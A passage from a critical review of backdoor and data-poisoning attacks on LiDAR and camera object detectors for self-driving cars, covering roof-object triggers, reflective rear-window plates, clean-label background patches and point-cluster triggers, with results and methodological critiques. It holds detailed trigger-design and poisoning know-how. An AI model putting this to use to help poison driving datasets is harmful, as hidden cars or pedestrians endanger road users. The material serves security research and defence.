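The digital tests used 100 frames from KITTI's validation data, with a simulated ball on every car. The ASR is the share of these cars that the poisoned detector missed. To measure the damage to normal performance, Zhang and colleagues compared how many cars the poisoned detector found in clean frames with how many an unpoisoned detector found. The table gives the results for the basic attack on PIXOR at a 14% poisoning rate.

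| Radius of the ball | ASR, random roof position | ASR, chosen position | Fewer clean cars found, random | Fewer clean cars found, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 53% | 71% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 0.3 m | 60% | 85% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 0.4 m | 74% | 92% | 6 points | 7 points |

Searching for a position adds 18 to 25 points. The size of the ball matters about as much, since the largest ball in a random position does slightly better than the smallest ball in the chosen position. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger ball returns more LiDAR points, which gives the model a clearer pattern to learn.

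On clean data, the poisoned detector scores 7 points lower than an unpoisoned one. The paper describes their performance as similar, but the loss is not negligible. If the unpoisoned detector finds 900 of 1,000 cars, the poisoned one finds 830. A developer who had trained an earlier version without the poisoned recordings would probably investigate the drop, but one with no earlier version for comparison might attribute it to the difficulty of the data.

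Lower poisoning rates weaken the attack but don't stop it. With the largest ball, both versions had success rates above 50% when 2% of the frames (about 65) were poisoned, and above 70% at 6%. At 14%, the fake-car version reached 75% with three copies of each fake car and 63% with one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this version's lower success to the remaining differences between the features of fake and real cars.

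They also ran the basic attack on two detectors that divide space differently. At the same poisoning rate, it hid 83% of cars from PointPillars and 63% from VoxelNet. They suggest that VoxelNet resisted the attack better because data augmentation during its training makes it rely on more robust features.

### Tests with a real car

For the road tests, Zhang and colleagues drove a car with an Ouster LiDAR on its roof towards a black Honda sedan, starting 30 metres away and stopping at 5. They trained PIXOR on poisoned KITTI data, with either a simulated cargo bag or a simulated ball as the trigger. The real bag measured 1.1 by 0.8 by 0.5 metres, and the ball had a radius of 0.4 metres. The table gives the ASR for both versions of the attack.

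| Test | Frames | Basic attack | Fake-car version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Exercise ball | 130 | 97% | 89% |
| Bag, 10 cm to the left or right | 427 | 92% | 89% |
| Ball, moved by 30 cm | 152 | 90% | – |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | 194 | 76% | 68% |
| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76% | 65% |
| Bag, on a moving car | 256 | 95% | 93% |
| Ball, with another car passing | 177 | 92% | 90% |

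These results are much more relevant to traffic than most of the camera tests, because they cover the 20 metres or so that a car needs to brake from 60 km/h. The trigger also worked on a real sensor, even though the model had been trained only on simulated versions of the trigger. In the test with a passing car, the detector still found the other vehicle, so the trigger had not simply stopped it from detecting vehicles altogether.

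The ball did better on the road than in the digital test, where the basic attack reached 92% and the fake-car version 75%. This is probably because the road tests involved one car in plain view at close range, whereas KITTI frames include distant and partly hidden cars that return few points.

The 187 frames are limited evidence. If the LiDAR scanned ten times a second, a common rate, they cover less than 20 seconds of driving. They all show the same sedan and come from the same sensor, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues also do not break the results down by distance. An ASR of 96% means the detector found the car in seven or eight of the frames. A tracker could pick up the car in time to brake if those frames came in a row at 25 metres, but it might never do so if they were scattered.

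### How much of this is the backdoor?

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned detector misses a car with the same object on its roof. Their ASR counts every missed car, including any the detector would have missed without a trigger. In the road test with the bag, the basic attack lowered detection by 6 points on clean frames, where the car's roof was empty, so the poisoned model missed the car in at least 6% of those frames.

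A large object on the roof might confuse even a detector trained on clean data. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that hid cars from such detectors with specially shaped roof objects. Their search makes this effect more likely because it picks the position where the trigger most disturbs a surrogate model trained on clean data. Some of the gain over random positions may therefore not come from poisoning.

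The backdoor must still account for a large part of the effect. The ASR of the basic attack climbed steadily towards 92% as the poisoning rate rose, while a ball's effect on a clean model would not depend on that rate. Zhang and colleagues also analysed how each part of the input affected the poisoned model's confidence in one KITTI car, and found that points at the trigger's position strongly reduced it. But their ASR curve starts at a poisoning rate of 2% instead of zero, and they did not analyse a clean model in the same way. Running a clean PIXOR on the 187 road frames with the bag would have shown how much of the effect came from the bag alone.

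Objects shaped differently from the training trigger can also activate the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained each detector with a sphere, a cylinder or a cube on the roof, then tested it with all three. The table gives the ASR of the basic attack.

| Object in the test | Trained with the sphere | Trained with the cylinder | Trained with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 92% | 80% | 91% |
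| Cylinder | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Cube | 52% | 39% | 68% |

The detector trained with the cube missed more cars with a sphere on the roof than cars with the cube. Zhang and colleagues present this as a test of shape, but the objects also differed in size. The sphere and the cylinder were 0.8 metres tall, and the cube was only 0.4. Seen from the front, the sphere covers 0.50 square metres and the cube 0.16. Size probably explains most of the difference, because a sphere with a radius of 0.2 metres, which covers 0.13 square metres, achieved 71% in the earlier test, close to the cube's 68%. Similarly, a detector trained with a 0.3-metre ball missed 85% of cars with that ball and 94% of cars with a 0.4-metre one.

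These detectors seem to have learned to ignore cars with large objects on their roofs in general, not just cars with this ball. The attacker's object and its position therefore don't have to match the training data exactly. The model could also miss a family's car because of its roof box, with no attacker nearby. As with CIS-BA's umbrella, the developer has a good chance of finding the problem, here by testing the model on cars with luggage, roof boxes and ladders.

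### Training with harmless roof loads

The obvious countermeasure is to add cars with objects on their roofs to the training data and keep their bounding boxes, so that the model learns to detect such cars. Zhang and colleagues tried this against the basic attack with the cargo bag. They added as many of these frames as there were poisoned ones, with spheres, cylinders and cuboids of random size in random places on the roofs. The ASR fell from 94% to 77%. With only cuboids, the shape closest to the bag, in three random sizes, it fell to 72%.

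The defence falls short because the model can fit both sets of examples by learning that a cuboid of one size in one place means "no car" and that other cuboids don't matter. The two sets conflict only if the random objects are close to the trigger in both size and position, and the defender doesn't know the trigger's size or position.

The experiment is a weak test of the idea, however, because a defender can easily generate more than one simulated roof load for every poisoned frame. Zhang and colleagues don't report what happens with five or ten times as many. They also suggest adding a camera or radar, which might still detect the car, but they did not test this, and they note that an attacker could extend the trigger to other sensors.

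### What the attacker needs to know

*Mirage* mistakenly lists this attack as black-box in a table comparing attacks on LiDAR detectors. The attack is grey-box in NIST's terms, because Zhang and colleagues state that their attacker knows the victim's architecture and uses it to build the surrogate. They argue that some companies publish their driving software and that an employee could leak the design.

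The mistake has a limited effect on the basic attack. Choosing a random roof position requires no surrogate and no knowledge of the model, and it still hid 53 to 74% of cars in the digital test. Knowing the architecture therefore raises the success rate by about 20 percentage points. The fake-car version depends much more on knowing the architecture, because the surrogate's features determine what the fake cars look like. Zhang and colleagues did not report a test in which the surrogate and the victim had different architectures, so we don't know whether fake cars designed for PIXOR would also fool PointPillars.

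The object's size is the other practical limit. An exercise ball 80 centimetres wide attracts attention on a car roof, unlike a cargo bag, though neither looks like an attack. Size is a greater problem when the attacker wants to hide something smaller than a car. Zhang and colleagues proposed putting a suitcase on the back of a bicycle but did not test it, and a pedestrian has no equivalent of a car roof to hold the trigger.

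A year later, Li, Wen and colleagues (2023) introduced a simpler attack in *BadLiDet*, adding small handmade changes to raw point clouds. According to *Mirage*, the attack doesn't depend on a particular model or trigger shape and often succeeds on several detectors. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) argue in *MOBA* that its triggers return too few points to work reliably at different distances and angles, and that the triggers of Zhang and colleagues are large enough to be easy to spot. They re-tested both attacks on real recordings and found much lower success rates, but they used a small plate instead of the original triggers, so their results don't show how well a cargo bag works.

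## Hiding or shrinking a car with a reflective plate

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi and colleagues replace the bulky roof object with a thin plate on the car's rear window. The plate measures 20 by 30 centimetres, is coated in white titanium dioxide paint and looks like a "Baby on Board" sign. Seen from behind, it covers about an eighth of the area of the largest exercise ball used in the roof attack. Most of the tests are of a resizing attack, in which the detector draws too small a box around the car, but the plate can also be used in a disappearance attack.

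The attacker adds simulated plates to cars in a public dataset, shrinks or deletes those cars' boxes, and republishes the data. This dirty-label attack requires no knowledge of the victim's detector and no influence on its training. The attacker needs to know the wavelength of the LiDAR's laser, however, because a material can reflect one wavelength well and absorb another.

### What intensity adds to a point

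The intensity of a LiDAR point measures how much of the pulse's light came back. In *Efficient LiDAR Reflectance Compression via Scanning Serialization*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2025) write that it depends on the material, the angle at which the pulse hits, the distance and the sensor's hardware. They also removed the intensities from KITTI's point clouds and ran pretrained detectors on the remaining data. PointPillars' average precision fell only from 78.4 to 74.2 for cars, but from 51.4 to 14.1 for pedestrians.

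Car detection probably suffers less because a car's shape is large and distinctive. A backdoor can still use the intensity of points on a car, because the detector receives those values and training can link them to a false bounding box.

Polished metal reflects light like a mirror (specular reflection). If the plate turns 10 degrees away from the sensor, the reflected pulse leaves at 20 degrees to the incoming one and misses the sensor. A rough white surface scatters light in many directions (diffuse reflection), so some of it returns to the sensor at most angles.

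Chaturvedi and colleagues scored each candidate material as 0.2 times its specular reflectance plus 0.8 times its diffuse reflectance, averaged over angles from 0 to 80 degrees. They describe the sum as a heuristic because the two effects aren't strictly additive. Titanium dioxide scored highest, at 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.26.

### Simulating the plate

The recordings that the attacker poisons never contained a plate, so the attacker has to calculate the points that a real one would have returned. For their intensity, Chaturvedi and colleagues use the Oren–Nayar model, which describes how rough surfaces scatter light. The model needs the directions in which light arrives and leaves. They treat these as unknown and average over them, which gives

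$$R \approx \frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A + \frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of light that the surface scatters, and $A$ and $B$ depend only on its roughness. For the paint, $\rho$ is 0.95, $A$ is 0.70 and $B$ is 0.38, so $R$ is about 0.26. The formula does not include angle or distance, so every point on the digital plate gets the same intensity.

The averaging doesn't quite suit a LiDAR because it includes light that leaves the plate sideways. *Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus et al., 2025) notes that a LiDAR is both the light source and the camera. It records only light that comes straight back, and rough surfaces are brighter in that direction. With the sideways angle set to zero instead of averaged, the same model gives 0.37.

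Neither value is remarkable. Marcus and colleagues tuned their simulated scans to an average intensity of about 0.3 to resemble KITTI, so a plate at 0.26 is no brighter than a typical point. Road signs are far brighter because they are retroreflectors, which send light back towards its source. *Calibrated Reflectivity*, by the LiDAR maker Ouster, describes a scale on which diffuse surfaces take values from 0 to 100 and retroreflectors take the rest, up to 255. The top value represents a reflection 864 times as strong as that of a perfect diffuse reflector. MOBA's paint should read about 95, which is within the diffuse range.

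The number of points has to match as well, because a real plate returns fewer of them from farther away. For a plate of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $d$, the simulation uses this many columns and rows of points:

$$n_y = \max\left(m,\frac{s\,w}{d}\right), \qquad n_z = \max\left(m,\frac{s\,h}{d}\right)$$

The constant $s$ depends on how closely the sensor spaces its pulses, and $m$ is a minimum. Suppose $s$ is 300, $w$ is 0.2 metres and $h$ is 0.3 metres. At 10 metres the plate gets 6 columns and 9 rows, or 54 points. At 30 metres it gets 2 columns and 3 rows, or 6 points, unless $m$ is larger than 2. Tripling the distance cuts the number of points to a ninth, as it would on a real scanner.

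### Results on new recordings

Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15% of KITTI's 3,712 training frames, or about 557, and trained the detectors on the full set. They then attached real plates to a vehicle and recorded about 500 samples with a LiDAR and a camera at various distances and angles. The table gives the ASR of the resizing attack in per cent, including results for two reduced versions of MOBA.

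| Detector | BadLiDet | Zhang and colleagues' attack | MOBA without simulated intensity | MOBA without distance scaling | Full MOBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 49.7 | 43.3 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 93.9 |
| SECOND | 40.2 | 34.3 | 57.1 | 79.6 | 94.0 |
| PointPillars | 46.2 | 39.5 | 53.1 | 85.7 | 90.2 |

The paper's text doesn't match these figures. It gives 49.7% and 43.3% as the average ASRs of the two earlier attacks, but those are the VoxelNet results alone, with the attacks' names swapped. The averages are 45.4% for BadLiDet and 39.0% for the attack by Zhang and colleagues. The text also reports a drop of 10 to 15 points from removing either part of the simulation, but removing the simulated intensity causes a drop of about 37 points on both SECOND and PointPillars.

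Both earlier attacks had to use MOBA's plate instead of their own triggers, so the comparison suggests only that MOBA's simulation suits a small plate better than the older procedures do.

The paper also doesn't make clear what counts as a success. It first defines the ASR as the share of samples in which the backdoor activates, then, for resizing, as the proportion by which the box shrinks. Many of the figures match a whole number of successes out of 49 (46 out of 49 is 93.9%), so they are probably shares of samples. In that case, we don't know how much a box had to shrink to count as a success. With 49 independent samples, an observed rate of 93.9% would be compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 98%, but samples of the same car are not independent.

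The amount of shrinkage matters for safety. If a box 4.4 metres long shrinks to half its length around its centre, its rear edge moves 1.1 metres away from the following vehicle, which might then stop too late. A smaller box also makes the whole car seem farther away in ShrinkBox, which uses a camera, but not here, because a LiDAR measures distance directly.

With full MOBA, mAP on cars with the plate fell to between 0.8 and 9.5. This doesn't show whether the plate hid the cars or only shrank their boxes, because shrinking a box by 12% in each dimension reduces its IoU to 0.68, below KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for cars. On PointPillars, the version without simulated intensity had an mAP of 0.2 but an ASR of 53%, so many boxes were wrong without counting as successful attacks.

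The evidence for hiding a car is weaker. Chaturvedi and colleagues list an ASR of 95.3% for disappearance on VoxelNet, but they also write that resizing had the higher ASR and that disappearance lowered mAP by more than 95%, so the 95.3% may be the fall in mAP. They report the two measures separately for MVX-Net, a detector that also uses a camera. Its mAP fell by 99.8%, but the ASR was only 58.3%.

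In further tests of the resizing attack, reported in the appendix, the ASR on VoxelNet was 70% at a poisoning rate of 5% (about 186 frames) and 90% at 10%. By viewing angle, the ASR was 91.7% from the left, 88.9% from straight behind and 96.4% from the right. These percentages are consistent with one failure from each direction (11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28 attempts succeeding), so they aren't evidence that the attack works better from one angle than another.

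The results by distance are harder to trust. The full attack succeeded in 100% of cases at close range, 80% at medium range and 100% at far range, but the paper doesn't give these ranges in metres. The version without distance scaling succeeded in 69%, 30% and 69% of cases. The main results give that version a success rate of at least 79.6% on every detector, but no average of the three figures can be higher than 69%.

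### Brightness, position and a missing control

To test whether realistic intensities matter, Chaturvedi and colleagues trained MVX-Net with different intensity values on the digital plate. The ASR was 95.9% with the calculated intensity, 91.8% with random values, 81.6% with no intensity and 79.6% with a fixed value of 0.5. If each test had 49 samples, the attack succeeded 47 times with the calculated intensity and 45 times with random values, which is no real difference.

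Random values may work because the detector learns to respond to the plate at any brightness. A fixed value of 0.5 could make the backdoor depend on a brightness that the real plate doesn't have. An attacker might therefore not need the reflectance model. The paper doesn't report testing random values on the LiDAR-only detectors, so we can't tell whether using them would recover the 37 points that SECOND and PointPillars lose without simulated intensity.

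Some of the effect probably comes from the plate's position. Much of a laser pulse passes through glass, so a car's windows appear as holes in the point cloud. Marcus and colleagues found these holes to be a strong cue for recognising vehicles. A detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 68.3 on their simulated cars with transparent windows and 62.7 on those with solid windows. A plate on the rear window fills part of such a hole. Chaturvedi and colleagues chose this spot partly because a dense patch of points stands out there.

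They also tested real plates made of other materials. The table lists each material's reflectances and score alongside its ASR. The three paper signs were white or printed to look like one of the metals.

| Material | Specular reflectance | Diffuse reflectance | Score | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide paint | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 95.9% |
| Aluminium | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 37.3% |
| Copper | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 78.4% |
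| Paper, three versions | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 46.1–51.0% |

The material ranked first by score also came first in the test, but the score does not predict the order of the others. Aluminium ranks second by score and last in the test. Copper has almost the same reflectances as aluminium, yet its ASR is 41 points higher. Something else, such as the angle of the plates or the conditions during each recording, may have affected the results.

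Paper scatters about 75% of the light, compared with 95% for the paint, according to data from Chaturvedi and colleagues, who nevertheless call the paper signs non-reflective. Their formula gives an intensity of 0.20 for paper and 0.26 for the paint. It is hard to see why this small difference would halve the ASR when random intensities in training had so little effect.

The paper signs may have succeeded about half the time because the backdoor responds to any sign of roughly this size on a rear window, much as the roof attack responded to other large objects. Alternatively, a sign in that position may disturb even a detector without a backdoor. Running a clean detector on the same recordings would distinguish between these explanations, but neither the article nor its appendix reports such a test, so we can't tell how much of the 90 to 94% comes from the poisoning.

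### Other sensors and moving traffic

The real recordings are the study's main contribution. Its digital plates were added to KITTI, which was recorded with a Velodyne LiDAR, while a picture of the test equipment in the conference version by Chaturvedi and colleagues shows an Ouster. An attacker may therefore be able to poison data from one sensor and use a plate that costs less than $10 to trigger the backdoor on another.

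The paper states that Ouster's LiDARs use 905-nanometre lasers, but Ouster's datasheet for a recent model lists 865 nanometres. The mistake is probably harmless, since *Mirage* treats the two wavelengths as equivalent for choosing reflective materials. More expensive sensors use 1,550 nanometres, and no one has shown that MOBA's plate works on those.

Matching intensities across sensors is a bigger uncertainty. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't publish the intensities that the real plate returned or a method for converting the Ouster's values to KITTI's scale, so only the ASR supports the claim that the digital plate matches the real one. Simulated intensities can transfer badly to real data. When Marcus and colleagues added them to simulated training data, average precision on real KITTI cars fell from 64.3 to 55.5.

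Developers may also remove reflectivity from a model's input for reasons unrelated to security. *3DLabelProp* (2025) found that LiDAR segmentation networks trained without it worked better on an unfamiliar dataset but worse on the one they had trained on. A detector without this input could still learn the plate's shape and position. The choice of dataset also matters. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) inserted objects with calculated intensities into three datasets. The objects were harder to tell from the background in the two datasets with low average intensity. MOBA's poisoned training data came only from KITTI.

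Zhang and colleagues tested their roof objects with a moving target car and with other traffic nearby, but Chaturvedi and colleagues report no results for either condition. They argue that the paint keeps its reflectance in rain because it repels water, but they give no separate ASR for wet plates. They also don't report how many frames in a row the attack lasted.

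## Poisoning without changing the labels

Nearly every attack described so far needs false annotations. In MOBA, for example, the attacker shrinks or deletes the boxes of cars that carry the plate. This makes the attack easier to detect, because anyone who draws the boxes over the sensor data can see when a car has none. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) note in *Attacking by Aligning* that an inspector only has to compare the number of objects in the image with the number in the annotation file.

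A developer can even remove such poison without suspecting an attack. For example, a company may routinely have a second team check its bounding boxes for careless annotation. Each box the team restores turns a poisoned example into one that works against the attacker, because the detector then trains on a car that has the trigger and is labelled "car".

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) write in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* that false annotations work only where the developer can't inspect the samples by hand, for instance because there are too many. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li call it implausible that an attacker could edit labels, since companies either review outside annotations or make their own. That claim is too strong where car owners upload recordings with their own bounding boxes. None of the studies discussed here measured how many deleted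 boxes a reviewer finds, so it is unclear how often review would catch altered labels.

Clean-label attacks avoid the problem, but on image classifiers they generally need more poisoned samples and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Detectors give attackers an opportunity that classifiers don't, because most of a street image contains no object and so correctly has no box.

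### A patch that comes to mean "background"

Cheng and colleagues make a detector miss objects by adding patches to the background of its training images. They add five small squares of random noise to each poisoned image, all outside the annotated boxes, and change nothing else. The detector learns to associate the patch with background, so when someone later puts the patch on a car, the detector doesn't report the car.

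In the classic YOLO design, each candidate box $j$ has a confidence $C_j$, and the part of the training loss that concerns this confidence is

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{background}} C_j^2 \;+\; \sum_{\text{object}} \big(C_j-\text{IoU}_j\big)^2$$

where $\text{IoU}_j$ is the candidate's overlap with the annotated box. Suppose a noise patch on an empty wall stands out enough for the detector to give it a confidence of 0.4. It adds $0.16\lambda$ to the loss, and training pushes the confidence towards zero. If 10% of COCO's 118,287 training images have five patches each, this happens in about 59,000 places, and the patch never once appears on an object.

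The detector's response to a patch on a car is therefore an extrapolation. A simplified detector would add up evidence into a raw score and convert it into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma$ used in BadDet+. If a car's features contribute +3, the confidence is 0.95. If the patch contributes −6 after training, the total is −3 and the confidence drops to 0.05. But the training data here doesn't force the patch's contribution to be large enough to cancel the car's, whereas BadDet's data does, because it includes people with a patch and no box.

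In the appearance attack, Cheng and colleagues put the patch in the centre of every object of one class and leave the boxes and labels unchanged. The second sum in the loss now raises the confidence wherever the patch appears, so a patch on an empty road later produces a box of that class. Their main target class was "hair dryer", which occurs in only about 190 training images (0.16%).

The table gives the COCO results as percentages. The clean-detector column shows how often a patch hid an object from a detector without a backdoor.

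| Detector | Poisoning rate, disappearance | ASR, disappearance | Clean detector, same patch | ASR, appearance | Clean mAP, honest training | Clean mAP, disappearance backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10 | 93.5 | 6.6 | 99.1 | 44.3 | 43.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 10 | 85.9 | 2.5 | 96.3 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| DETR | 100 | 50.7 | 1.6 | 94.2 | 39.9 | 39.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 | 77.0 | 2.5 | 91.9 | 40.3 | 40.1 |

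The disappearance test is stricter than most because it includes only objects that the same detector had found without the patch and that are at least five times the patch's width and height. These restrictions, together with the low figures for clean detectors, are good evidence that the poisoned training causes the effect.

The poisoning rates are less impressive, because every training image for DETR and Faster R-CNN contained patches, which only someone who supplies the whole dataset could arrange. The abstract reports an ASR of more than 92% at a 5% poisoning rate, but that result is for YOLOv3 alone, and its ASR was 43.9% at a 1% rate. One likely reason for the difference between the detectors is that YOLO penalises confidence at every background position, whereas the first stage of Faster R-CNN samples only a few of them.

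In principle, this attack suits someone who can only put up posters along a road and wait for a mapping car, because the company's annotators would correctly leave the posters unboxed. But 5% of COCO is about 5,900 images, and a car films each poster for only a few seconds, so the attacker would probably need many posters to supply that many images.

The appearance results come from rare classes (hair dryers, toasters and scissors). With a patch on every hair dryer in the training set, the detector could largely rely on the patch instead of learning what a hair dryer looks like. Any damage to this one class would barely change the mAP. To create phantom pedestrians, an attacker would have to patch every image with a person in it, a large share of the dataset, unless patching some of them is enough. Cheng and colleagues didn't test that.

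After fine-tuning on 21,000 clean images, the appearance attack still succeeded nearly every time and the disappearance attack more than 90% of the time. On street images from BDD100K, which the detector had not trained on, the ASR was 97.5% for disappearance and 91.2% for appearance.

Correctly labelled images can still look suspicious, since five squares of noise are easy to see. With all images poisoned, half-transparent patches worked almost as well on YOLOv3 as solid ones (98.7% against 99.5%), as did a copyright mark (99.4%). A copyright mark looks ordinary on a photograph from the web but would look strange in a car's own recordings.

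### Labels that are right only at full size

In two other camera attacks, the label looks correct to a human reviewer but is wrong for the image the detector receives. Detection software usually shrinks large photographs before training, and common shrinking methods read only some of the original pixels. An attacker who alters mainly those pixels can make a large image that looks normal but turns into a different picture when shrunk.

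*TransCAB* (2022) describes such an attack with a blue T-shirt as the trigger. The large image shows a street scene with correct boxes. When shrunk, it also shows a person in the T-shirt, who has no box. With 20 poisoned images out of 14,041, YOLOv4 missed people in the T-shirt in 90 to 94% of cases, averaged over 16 real videos. When the 20 images were chosen at random, the ASR was as low as 59%. The attacker has to know what size the victim shrinks the images to and which resizing method they use.

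Han and colleagues compared hidden and open label changes on the same four lane-detection models. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one lying down, and they measured how far the predicted direction of travel deviated from the true one. The average deviation was 19 to 26 degrees with openly false annotations and 21 to 35 degrees with the hidden version, compared with at most about 4 degrees for clean models. Both versions poisoned less than 3% of the training images. In a road test of the hidden version, a small unmanned vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road.

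Hiding the false label did not make these attacks less successful, because the model still trained on a false label. For the same reason, they are not clean-label attacks in the strict sense, and a developer can see the mismatch by checking the boxes against the shrunken images.

### Sixteen cars with a cluster of points

Parsons and Li try to make a LiDAR detector report pedestrians and cyclists as cars. They imagine an attacker who places an object on cars that a company's data-collection vehicle will pass. The company's annotators then correctly label those cars as cars. The attacker never touches an annotation and knows nothing about the victim's detector. By contrast, BadMDA, a clean-label attack on vehicles that share their sensor features, needs inside access to the model.

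The object has to return a pattern of points that detectors learn to associate with cars. To find one, Parsons and Li adapt *Narcissus* (2022), a method for image classifiers that needs examples of only the target class. They train a surrogate, 3DSSD, on nuScenes and then on cars from KITTI, so that it learns only to tell cars from background. 3DSSD processes points directly, so the search avoids the problem that PIXOR's cells caused in the roof attack.

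The search starts with 250 random points in a ball with a radius of 1 metre. It then moves them to minimise, over many scenes $x$,

$$\sum_x \big[\,L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{place}} + L_{\text{density}}\,\big]$$

The first term falls as the surrogate becomes more confident that there is a car at the cluster. The second falls as the centre of the predicted box approaches the centre of the cluster, and the third rewards having several candidate boxes nearby. None of the terms requires the cluster to be shaped like a car. When Parsons and Li tried a car-shaped box of points at a poisoning rate of 2%, it made the detector classify only 26% of pedestrians and cyclists as cars, compared with 61% for the ball.

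The attack added the cluster to one car in each of 16 of the 3,260 training frames, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. It replaced each point in the cluster with four slightly shifted copies, for 1,000 points per cluster. The victim model was an already trained PointPillars detector, fine-tuned on this poisoned set.

In all 16 frames the cluster belongs to an object labelled "car", so the extra training should strengthen the link between the cluster and that label. When the cluster later surrounds a pedestrian, its points far outnumber the pedestrian's own. With the LiDAR assumed earlier for the exercise ball, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about 87 points at 20 metres. Parsons and Li add that PointPillars condenses each vertical column of points before it processes wider shapes, so it responds strongly to a dense cluster however the points are arranged vertically.

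The test used 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. A misclassification counts if the detector no longer reports the person and reports a car within 3 metres of the cluster, with a confidence of at least 0.1. The random ball in the table has the same size and number of points as the optimised cluster, but its points keep their initial positions. The middle columns give percentages of the test objects, and the last column gives the change in clean mAP, in points.

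| Detector | Trigger | Reported as a car | Missed, with no car in its place | Total disrupted | Change in clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Random ball | 42.0 | 58.0 | 100.0 | −7.7 |
| PointPillars | Optimised cluster | 73.0 | 26.0 | 99.0 | −6.1 |
| SECOND | Random ball | 56.5 | 27.5 | 84.0 | −6.0 |
| SECOND | Optimised cluster | 47.5 | 27.0 | 74.5 | −5.3 |

On PointPillars, the optimised cluster turned 83% of cyclists and 63% of pedestrians into cars, against 55% and 29% for the random ball.

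### What the random ball can and can't rule out

The random ball disrupted every detection on PointPillars, so optimising the points only changed what the detector reported instead. The random ball would work better for an attacker who wants a vehicle to miss a pedestrian altogether, because it left nothing in the person's place 58% of the time. If the detector reports a car where a pedestrian stands, the planner still receives an obstacle at that location.

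The random ball is also a backdoor trigger, because Parsons and Li poisoned a separate training set with it and trained a detector on that set with the same schedule. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the optimisation, not of the poisoning. They report results for the original, unpoisoned PointPillars only on clean data, without either trigger in the scene. They also don't say whether the detector had found the 200 people before the points were added, which Cheng and colleagues did require.

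Other results suggest that the inserted points cause most of the disruption by themselves. Parsons and Li varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% (three frames) to 15%, along with the size and density of the cluster. Total disruption was above 80% in most of the 360 combinations and changed little with the poisoning rate. A backdoor's effect should weaken as the poisoning rate falls, but a thousand points on top of a pedestrian hide the person's shape from any detector, poisoned or not.

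The share of people reported as cars rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off at a rate of 5 to 10%, which suggests that the poison has some effect. But the search chose the cluster because a surrogate trained on clean data classified it as a car. The cluster might therefore work as an ordinary adversarial example on an unpoisoned detector, which could explain part of the 31-point gain over the random ball. Running the unpoisoned PointPillars on the same 200 scenes would show how much of the 73% is due to the backdoor.

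The results for SECOND weaken the case for optimisation further. Parsons and Li used a larger ball, a poisoning rate of 10% and a looser rule that accepted a car up to 5 metres away. At a confidence threshold of 0.1, the random ball still did better, succeeding in 56.5% of cases against 47.5% for the optimised cluster. At a threshold of 0.5, the rates fell to 8.0% and 25.5%. Optimisation therefore raised the confidence of the false detections but did not produce more of them. Even with twenty times the poisoning rate of the main test, a vehicle that ignores detections below 0.5 would detect a false car in only about a quarter of cases with the optimised cluster.

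Each result also comes from a single training run, and another run may give a rather different number. In the comparison of shapes, the ball made the detector label 61% of people as cars at a poisoning rate of 2%. The main test reached 73% at a quarter of that rate, apparently with a ball of the same size and density. If more poison makes the attack stronger, this difference must come largely from variation between runs.

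Clean mAP fell 6.1 points, from 63.6 to 57.5, which is enough for a developer to notice. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the extra training rather than the poison, because the detector trained with the random ball lost even more. That detector was also poisoned, so the comparison doesn't prove their claim. They are probably right, though, since the loss stayed at roughly 5 to 9 points across the whole range of poisoning rates. Even so, a developer would have little reason to use a detector that extra training had made worse.

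### A ball two metres wide

Parsons and Li tested the cluster only by adding points to recorded data, and it would be hard to reproduce with a real object. They centred it on the victim, so a ball 2 metres across surrounds almost the whole pedestrian. They also inserted 1,000 points regardless of distance, whereas a solid ball of that size would return about 1,290 points at 10 metres, 320 at 20 metres and 140 at 30 metres with the LiDAR assumed earlier.

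The proposed device is a set of small chrome reflectors on thin black struts, which a pedestrian could wear like a backpack or a cyclist could mount on a rear rack. The illustrated version is 40 centimetres across and has 30 reflectors, each 2 centimetres wide. It is meant to make people go undetected rather than be classified as cars. In the tests, misclassification stayed low for every ball with a radius of 0.9 metres or less, so we can learn little about the 73% figure from this device.

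Even its effect on detection is uncertain. At 10 metres, the assumed LiDAR's pulses land 3.5 centimetres apart horizontally and 7 centimetres apart vertically, and most would pass between the reflectors. If we ignore the beam's width, about four of the 30 reflectors would return a point.

### What correct labels cost

The fairest comparisons come from studies that tested both kinds of attack on the same model. Dunnett and colleagues reran the background-patch attack, which they had found to depend on patch size, using either fixed-size or randomly sized patches in training. The table gives the ASR (%) on COCO for this attack and for plain box deletion, with test patches scaled to each object.

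| Detector | Boxes deleted | Correct labels, one patch size | Correct labels, random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 39.7 | 38.2 | 61.9 |
| FCOS | 35.1 | 33.4 | 55.2 |
| DINO | 97.4 | 32.2 | 79.9 |

The attack with correct labels and random sizes was the stronger one on Faster R-CNN and FCOS, but on DINO it was 17 points weaker. DINO's clean mAP also fell from 50.4 to 38.5, although deleting boxes lowered it just as much. Dunnett and colleagues kept each attack's original poisoning rate, so some of the differences may reflect how much data was poisoned.

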